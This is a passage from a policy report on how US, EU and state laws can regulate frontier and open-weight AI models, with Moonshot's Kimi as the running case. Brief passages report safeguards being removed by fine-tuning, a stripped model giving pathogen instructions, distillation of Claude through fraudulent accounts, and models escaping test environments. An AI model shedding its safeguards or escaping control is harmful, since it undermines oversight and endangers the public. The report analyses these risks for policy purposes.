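The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace much of this with a national system. Representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

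| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Required link | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
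| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every frontier developer to publish release reports and report incidents. Any developer that failed to do so could be fined. Incidents would include any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. Large developers would also need a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and federal registration.

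The spending test would also cover well-funded startups with little revenue so far. Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in 2025, could qualify as a large developer long before its revenue reached California's $500 million threshold, if it also trained a model above the compute threshold.

A third tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, with a report at least every six months. Anthropic easily meets the revenue test. Most Chinese startups are far below these thresholds.

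The bill has no separate rules for foreign developers. "Foreign commerce" usually means trade between the United States and other countries, so Moonshot would be covered if it sold to Americans and crossed the compute threshold. But only AI spending in interstate or foreign commerce counts towards the $1 billion threshold for the "large" tier. Moonshot could argue that the salaries and electricity it pays for in Beijing don't count, which might keep it out of that tier.

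The bill does not exempt open-weight developers either. It lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If Kimi K3 had been above the threshold, Moonshot might have had to report once when it launched the paid service and again when it published the weights.

The Commerce Secretary could order a frontier developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. That last group might include a cloud company under contract with Moonshot, but probably not an unconnected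 person who had downloaded and fine-tuned the weights.

Federal courts would be better placed than California's to hear a case against a foreign lab. When a case arises under federal law and no state's courts have jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, a federal court can consider the defendant's dealings with the whole country. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution limits federal courts' jurisdiction less strictly than state courts'. A year-long breach of the main duties could bring $365 million in fines, which is enough to justify bringing a case.

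The government would still have to serve papers in China and collect the money. Under the bill, large developers would provide contact details, but foreign ones wouldn't have to appoint someone in the United States to accept legal papers. Foreign carmakers already have to do this before they import vehicles. A similar rule for AI developers would remove much of the delay, at least for those willing to obey it.

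The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules on developers' safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The ban has no expiry date and protects AI developers of any size, while the federal duties begin only above 10^26 operations. A model below that threshold could therefore be subject to neither federal nor state safety duties in these areas.

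If Congress passed the bill as written, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and states could no longer set lower ones for the duties the bill takes over. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 and cover models like Kimi K3.

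## Enforcing rules against weights anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can get every copy back. Governments can still control much of the model's commercial use, because the largest models need more hardware than most companies own, and governments can inspect and fine the cloud companies that supply it.

Closed models are far easier to stop than open-weight ones. In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this "kill switch" helped Chinese developers of open-weight models.

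That is plausible, because a company that had built its software on Fable needed a replacement at once, while a company running its own copy of a Chinese model could carry on as before. Being easy to regulate is therefore a commercial disadvantage, on top of the cost of any safety work.

### Before publication

A government order can cover every copy of a model only if it comes before the developer uploads the weights. Until then, a government with power over the developer can require tests, delay the release or forbid it. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on the blog dri.es, argues that each rule should target whoever controls the relevant decision. By that reasoning, a government that wants to stop an open-weight release should target the developer, though the post supports so strong a measure only in rare cases.

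Washington has that power over Amazon and Brussels has it over Mistral, but only Beijing can reliably stop Moonshot. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted in August that Chinese labs had kept releasing open models despite years of predictions that the government would stop them.

### Public repositories

After a developer publishes weights, an authority can order the developer or the hosting site to take down the page. Most Western users get their weights from Hugging Face, which American courts can reach. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $12.9 billion (Semafor, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*, 2026). Nvidia has far more to lose than Hugging Face by defying a government, but it also has more lawyers and a record of lobbying against limits on open models.

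In Europe, national authorities can order a hosting site to remove illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the law Berlin's regulator used against DeepSeek's app. The law defines illegal content broadly enough that a model offered in breach of the AI Act might qualify, but no court has ruled on this.

Chinese labs also publish on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. An American or European order would be much less likely to get models removed from it. Developers can also release models without a hosting site, as Mistral did in 2023 when it released its first model as a torrent, a file that users download in pieces from one another's computers.

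A site can automatically block exact copies of a banned file by comparing digital fingerprints, but retrained or compressed versions have different fingerprints, so this check misses them. Hugging Face used a modified copy of Z.ai's GLM model after its break-in. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in an interview relayed by Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026) that the model was a derivative distributed by Nvidia, not the original Chinese release. Deleting Z.ai's page would not have removed that version.

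### What the EU can withdraw or recall

On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI, which can obey such an order by changing settings on its own servers.

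The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for the models inside them, but the definitions give a good idea of what lawmakers had in mind. Withdrawal stops a product already in the supply chain from reaching more customers. Recall aims to get the product back from the people who have it, take it out of service or disable it. The developer of a closed model does both by ending access.

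If the Commission restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could change the model's licence to exclude users in the EU and ask Hugging Face to block European downloads. Meta has already excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licences for some of its Llama models. But Europeans could still download Kimi from copies that other people had posted.

To withdraw the model, Moonshot would delete its own pages and stop supplying European customers. Its licence requires large hosts to sign agreements with it, and it could also try to end those agreements if the contracts allow it. Moonshot presumably wrote this licence clause to make money, but a regulator could also use it, whereas DeepSeek has no such agreements.

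A recall would achieve little because Moonshot has no list of everyone with a copy and can't disable those copies remotely. A carmaker can write to registered owners, who bring their cars back because the repair is free. The closest equivalent for Moonshot would be to publish a safer version and ask users to switch. Companies worried about liability might switch, but anyone who wanted the dangerous abilities would keep the old files.

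The order would also bind only Moonshot, because a cloud company selling access to Kimi isn't the provider. Many cloud companies would probably stop selling access anyway to avoid trouble. Cornelißen adds that before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer binding commitments. This is a sensible way to deal with a cooperative company, but people can keep downloading an open-weight model during the talks.

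### Why most users of a large model need a host

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, which already involves a good deal of compression, they take up:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

To answer at normal speed, a server has to hold a model's weights in the memory of its AI chips. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory (141 per chip). That is 272 gigabytes less than Kimi K3's weights take up, and the server also needs memory for the conversations it is processing. Kimi K3 therefore needs at least two of these servers working together.

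Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, renting 16 chips for a year costs about $420,000. That would buy 42 billion output tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's list price. A company will do better to pay a host unless it has a very large workload or data it can't share.

This dependence gives governments their best chance to enforce rules after a model's weights are published. A host that serves the model can filter requests, keep records and ban users, much as OpenAI does. A government could require hosts to do these things, or forbid them from serving any model whose developer hasn't published test results.

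A duty on hosts would also remove some of the cost advantage that an outside developer gains by skipping safeguards, because the host would have to pay for them. If the safeguards cost as much as the 10% that OpenAI charges for processing data in a particular region, a host would have to raise the price of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from $10 to $11 per million output tokens. The host could run its own tests before offering the model, but they wouldn't make up for those Moonshot should have run before release.

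In September, the US government was reportedly considering a stricter approach, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). By mid-October, it had imposed no blanket ban on those models, according to Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

A company that only rents out machines has much less control than one that serves a model, because it knows who pays the bill but normally doesn't inspect what customers run. A criminal group could rent the 16 chips for a weekend for about $2,300, or less with stolen accounts. The hardware requirement therefore limits everyday use by people with little money more than it limits a well-organised attacker.

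The hardware barrier is also getting lower. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. Users who accept slower answers can keep most of a model in cheaper, ordinary memory.

### Small models and private copies

Many open models do not need a host. Hedlin contrasts models that require specialised hardware with those that run on a personal device, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer. The same half-byte calculation shows how much their difference in size matters.

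| Parameters | Size of the weights | What can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming PC with a 24 GB graphics card |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight 141 GB chips each |

Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make compressed models easy to run at home. Gomes points out that running models locally removes the monitoring that cloud services make possible. There is also no host that an authority could order to cut off the user.

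Small models are weaker than large ones, but they don't stay far behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models a single gaming graphics card could run trailed the leading models by a year or less. If that still holds, regulators have about a year after an ability first appears in a large model before people can run a model with it at home. In that time they could fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies, which would help protect people regardless of who had the model.

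Rules are harder to enforce against companies that run their own copies than against cloud hosts, but easier than against private users. A regulator can tell a bank to stop using a model and send inspectors to check, because banks already have to explain their software. Most other companies aren't inspected this way. They would probably obey a ban, since few would risk prosecution to save money on software, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if they didn't.

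Authorities can realistically enforce rules against a private individual only after a crime. Police can seize the computer, and prosecutors can charge the owner with hacking or fraud no matter which model the owner used.

### Rules that require safeguards

MacCarthy notes that people with a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it gave him instructions. The test did not show that the instructions would have worked.

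Safeguards can also fail by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for other purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage. A hospital could download a model that had passed every required test and unknowingly make it less safe by training it on medical notes.

A rule that requires a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore guarantees much less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Amazon and Anthropic could spend the same amount on safeguards to meet the same legal duty, but the public would get less protection from Amazon's because only Anthropic could keep its safeguards in place after release.

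Regulators can partly correct for this by testing an open-weight model as if its safeguards were already gone, and by giving more credit for measures that are harder to undo, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A user could teach the model the missing material, but would first have to find it and know how to use it. According to Özcan and colleagues, because open-weight models are hard to monitor, the EU's Code of Practice puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warnings to companies that build on the models.

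Safeguards on a host's servers are harder to remove than those built into an open-weight model. If a cloud company checks requests before they reach Kimi, its customers can't remove the filter, because both the filter and the model run on the company's servers. A rule about filtering misuse therefore makes more sense for the host than for the developer of an open-weight model.

### Would a ban stop only law-abiding users?

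The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights are "shared globally in minutes" after publication. Peng thinks a US ban would take them away from legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download them.

A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection could download Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights in 19 minutes. Over a 100-megabit home connection, the download would take about 31 hours, but the user would only have to do it once.

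MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. An attacker still needs a place to download the weights and computers to run them on, and US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would push a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. MacCarthy concedes that the law can't easily reach facilities and customers abroad, and hopes that cooperation with China could fill that gap.

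*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Chinese models should be banned only if they fail a safety test, not for being Chinese.

Peng and MacCarthy are largely talking about different users. If every major American cloud dropped Kimi, most American companies would stop using it, and regulated developers would get those customers back. But a ransomware gang would be delayed by only a few days. A hosting ban would therefore do more to protect Anthropic's sales than to prevent deliberate attacks, even though it is justified on safety grounds.

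MacCarthy's case is stronger for accidents. A model can break out of a test environment or alter another company's systems while a law-abiding business is using it. Such businesses obey bans, so removing a badly behaved model from the main cloud services would prevent many of these accidents even if every criminal kept a copy.

A ban would also make defenders' work harder. Delangue opposes restricting American access to Chinese models because Hugging Face had to keep sensitive data on its own machines during the attack, and only an open model let it do so. An exception for security teams might help, but a company under attack can't wait long for a permit.

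### Where export controls can work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in September, Khawam (2026) takes a position between Peng's and MacCarthy's. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where trade has to pass through a few companies.

An export control requires a licence before goods, software or technology leave a country or reach certain foreigners. It is poorly suited to stopping an American from downloading Kimi, because the model is coming into the United States. US export rules also generally exclude freely published software, as Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. The first US control on model weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered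 only certain advanced closed models, and the next administration dropped the framework within months.

The better chokepoints come before a model's weights are published. One is the supply of advanced chips, which are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. Another is access to closed models, since a lab that wants to distil Claude has to send it a great many questions. Neither is secure. Stout reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House alleges that Moonshot also used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

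After a model's weights are published, restricting access to chips can still hinder anyone who wants to run a large model for many customers, but not someone running a small model on a gaming PC.

The June order against Anthropic relied on the newer idea that giving a foreigner access to a hosted model requires an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented and warns that it creates uncertainty for cloud companies. If the idea holds up, the government might use it to stop an American cloud company from serving a dangerous open model to customers abroad. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a reply to a foreign user's prompt is an export.

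According to an analysis in Just Security, applying export controls to American open-weight releases would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

### Encryption, printed guns and deleted models

Export controls have been far less effective on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

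In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon that needed an export licence. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's code as a book, which people could take overseas and scan.

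The same controls worked much better on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version with deliberately weak encryption because it couldn't risk breaking the law. In 1995, a French researcher cracked a message protected by that version in eight days. The government largely abandoned the controls in January 2000. By then, the law had weakened commercial products for about a decade while free copies of a stronger program circulated. Peng expects much the same from a ban on open models.

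Files for 3D-printed guns are a closer match for the risk. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted plans for a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to take them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites kept them available. After years of lawsuits, the Commerce Department in 2020 began to require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, even though it exempts most published software. The US government can therefore restrict published files if it considers them dangerous enough.

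Better designs for printed guns have continued to spread, and police in several countries have found the guns. British police can still arrest anyone who has one, because the gun is illegal however its owner obtained the plans. An AI model has no equivalent physical product for police to find. The nearest thing is a room full of expensive chips, which only the largest models need.

AI developers have also tried to remove leaked copies of their own models. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights as a torrent. Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, which could remove copies from their own sites but could not stop the torrent.

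A Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then deleted it after realising that it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already saved the weights and put them back online. Microsoft had released the model under a licence that allowed redistribution, so the copies were legal. If a safety rule forced DeepSeek to delete a model it had released under the MIT licence, users who had saved the weights could likewise keep sharing them under that licence.

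The makers of LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to online images used to train AI, had more success. They took it offline in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Old copies and the models trained on them still existed, but researchers had a lawful replacement and a strong reason to use it. Regulators could learn from this that people are more likely to give up a dangerous model if they can switch to a safe one that does the same job.

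### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop people from publishing something, and courts have sometimes applied it to computer code. In a case over encryption, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protected source code.

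Weights may get less First Amendment protection than source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. For example, reading the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model wouldn't tell anyone what its engineers think. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

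Other lawyers disagree. One Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because of how developers make them and from what. If courts accepted this, the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle view that weights may have some constitutional protection, but that this doesn't rule out safety laws in general.

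Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them for what they do. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it targeted the program's function. Similar reasoning would support banning a model that could attack hospitals, but not banning one for its political answers.

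Moonshot's location in Beijing doesn't settle the matter, because Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about a copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The emergency powers law that presidents use for sanctions also exempts informational materials. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

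Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. To ban a film, a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove its case. A review of AI models with a 30-day limit and a quick hearing before a judge would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than an open-ended power to refuse a license.

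Rules for hosts would be easier to defend in court than a ban on the files, and Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that penalised app stores and hosting companies for supporting TikTok while it had a Chinese owner. The app stopped working in the United States the next day, before the law took effect, and came back within hours when the incoming president promised not to enforce it.

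## Companies that build on foreign open-weight models

An American company that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model benefits from the developer's low costs. Regulators could easily fine such a company, but the EU, California and New York put most of their safety duties on whoever trained the model. Companies that adapt a model usually have very few duties.

### Three American users

The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, gave the committees documents and briefings.

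Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Airbnb favoured Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has also said that the vast majority of its AI work uses American models.

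DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. One of these models could take up to six months to replace because it is part of a larger system, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's AI lab found both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before, so American developers can still compete for at least some of this work.

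Anysphere went further and built its own model on a Chinese one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning in conditions that closely imitated the real Cursor product (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). Anysphere sells the result under its own name and did not mention Kimi at the launch. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company.

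Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens for the next version, Composer 2.5, about a tenth of the rate for Claude Opus 4.7. Digital Applied (2026) attributes the low price to the free base model. Most of that saving is unrelated to safety rules, but a company that runs its own copy of a model also decides which requests to block, and it can save money by blocking none.

### How common this is

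Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' report. That share excludes closed models. A download for a student's experiment also counts the same as one for a model that answers 80,000 messages a day, and a company that copies one download onto a thousand servers is counted once.

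*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Many are probably hobby projects, and commercial derivatives such as Composer 2 don't appear on the site because their makers keep the weights private.

Lawmakers have also cited reports on the routing service OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models supplied more than 30% of the tokens that American companies used there each week after 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it probably attracts customers who shop around on price. Its figures wouldn't include the purchases that large companies often make directly from OpenAI or a cloud provider, or Airbnb's use of Qwen on rented servers. Token counts also overstate the use of models that write long answers, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

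Spending figures, by contrast, understate how many companies use these models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so a count based on Alibaba's American sales would miss both.

The best-known figure, that 80% of American startups use Chinese models, seems to come from a 2025 estimate by Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, not from a survey. Casado was talking only about startups that use open models, which he put at 20% to 30% of all startups. That would mean 16% to 24% of all startups use Chinese models.

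Chinese models are popular with developers who want open weights. Their share of all AI that American businesses use is probably much smaller, but nobody has a good figure for it.

### The EU's one-third rule

A company that puts Kimi into a product doesn't normally become the model's provider, so under the EU AI Act the duty to test the model stays with its developer, Moonshot. However, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model if the company's changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

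Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a company building on a developer's model doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of one of the Act's general thresholds instead.

| Original model | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Compute known, or possible to estimate | One third of the original compute |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
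| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Suppose a European travel company wants a chatbot that answers questions the way its own staff do. It downloads a model with 32 billion parameters that the developer trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly the published figures for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It then fine-tunes the model on 200,000 old customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 600 million tokens. The formula for training compute gives:

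Original training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The fine-tuning used about one sixty-thousandth of the original model's training compute. To become a provider, the company would have to train the model on more than 12 trillion tokens. If a chip costs $3 an hour and performs about 500 trillion useful operations a second, the fine-tuning costs around $200, and reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $4 million.

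If Alibaba had kept its figures secret, the threshold could have been about 70 times lower, at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The travel company would still be far below it, but a company that spent $60,000 on chips could then count as a provider.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when fine-tuning a model makes a company a provider. Its *General FAQ* explains that this should happen only in exceptional cases, so that most companies can build on existing models without an excessive burden.

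### Who answers for an ordinary fine-tune

In the example, Alibaba remains the provider of the original model. The travel company is responsible for the chatbot as an AI system and must, for instance, make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that the fine-tuned model itself complies.

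The Commission holds companies that heavily modify a model responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the model's risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee lighter changes and allow for them in its risk assessment. Moonshot would have to do that for Kimi K3 if it is a systemic-risk model. The Qwen model in the example is below the threshold, so nobody has to test the original or the modified version for dangerous capabilities.

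A cheap modification can also do a lot of damage. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees' report estimates that cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400. If all of that money went on renting chips, and the model is about the size of the older GLM-5, the work used roughly a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the one-third line. The law firm DLA Piper has also seen institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets.

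The Commission could still treat whoever removed the safeguards as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the test is whether the model changed significantly. But it would first have to find out about the change, and a company below the threshold has no reason to report it.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes judging a modified model by how its behaviour has changed. That test would cover the $4,400 modification, but the travel company would have to test the model before and after its $200 fine-tune to learn whether the law applied to it. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is only one factor. The AI Office may also be moving in this direction. CADE's *European Commission clarifies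 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer official answers in which a company's duties can depend both on how much it modifies a model and on how much control it has over the resulting system.

### Composer 2 as a possible exception

Cursor may be one of the few companies that have passed the one-third threshold. Lee Robinson, a vice-president there, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or about nine times the threshold.

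For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate practice attempts, and the guidelines don't make clear whether that compute counts. But Cursor would stay below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its compute counted.

Composer 2 might even be a systemic-risk model. Moonshot built K2.5 on Kimi K2, whose main training run took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, the total was at least 1.2 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights a developer starts from toward this threshold. Cursor could argue that a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose, or that Composer 2 isn't among the most advanced models.

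If those arguments failed, the EU would require Cursor to carry out the evaluations and risk reduction that Moonshot may never have done. The Commission could enforce this much more easily against a San Francisco company with paying customers across Europe than against Moonshot. But Cursor's paperwork would cover only its own changes, so its training-data summary wouldn't have to include the data Moonshot used.

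When the Commission wrote the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third threshold but thought the number could grow. Reinforcement learning makes that growth more likely, because a company can now use more compute to improve a free model than the original developer used to train it.

### Licences that exclude Europe

A company can also become the provider without changing the model. If the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, and another company builds the model into a product and brings it to the EU, the Commission treats that second company as the provider.

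Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has licences that seem to meet this test. Its terms for Hunyuan-Large and Hunyuan-A13B exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea, and forbid using the models or their outputs there.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, a 2025 family of models, only partly excludes the EU, because it still lets Europeans use products that contain the model. Meta therefore allows an American company to build a chatbot on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris. Meta probably remains the model's provider under EU rules, because the European Commission accepts an exclusion only if it covers such products too.

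DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence that Alibaba uses for many Qwen models have no territorial limits. Both companies keep the provider's duties, at least formally.

In Tencent's case, the rule's duties would fall mainly on companies that were already breaking its licence, because a company that obeys the licence can't bring Hunyuan to Europe. The duties would also be very hard to fulfil, since the importer would have to summarise training data it had never seen and, for a systemic-risk model, evaluate and reduce risks without the developer's help.

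Shifting the duties this way can also multiply the cost. If a proper set of tests cost $5 million (an invented figure), ten importers would spend a total of $50 million on tests that Tencent could have run once. Hunyuan would probably lose any price advantage it had in Europe, while Tencent would keep its savings everywhere else.

If Moonshot adopted a similar licence, law-abiding companies would have to stop using new Kimi models in their European products. Regulated developers such as Mistral would gain customers even if the Commission never collected a fine from Moonshot. Moonshot has little reason to give up those sales unless it takes EU enforcement seriously.

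### No equivalent in California or New York

Airbnb and DoorDash are based in San Francisco and earn far more than $500 million a year, so California could easily regulate them. But neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act puts duties on them for adapting Qwen or Kimi, because only a company's own training seems to count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Even Cursor is probably well below the state laws' compute threshold. On the estimate above, its share of Composer 2's training took about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If K2.5 took much more compute than K2, that figure would be higher, but it would have to be eleven times higher to reach the threshold. The same model could therefore subject Cursor to the EU's strictest duties but to none in its home state.

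Neither state has a version of the one-third rule, and neither makes a company responsible for a model merely for bringing it into the state. If the original developer used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Moonshot probably did for Kimi K3, no company in the chain has to publish or report anything under these laws.

### Whether to put duties on these companies

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by making companies that adapt foreign models responsible for them. Regulators can reach such a company's money and staff, and the company controls the finished product. Airbnb can check how its assistant answers guests, add a filter or switch it off, none of which Alibaba can do. If enough customers needed test results before they could use a model, Moonshot would also have a commercial reason to supply them, which might persuade it more than a request from EU regulators.

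Companies that adapt a foreign open-weight model know very little about how the developer trained it, and some flaws are hard to find without that knowledge. Bot Mutiny mentions research, cited by the House committees, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to a politically sensitive topic. A food delivery company that tested a model only on orders and refunds would not notice this flaw.

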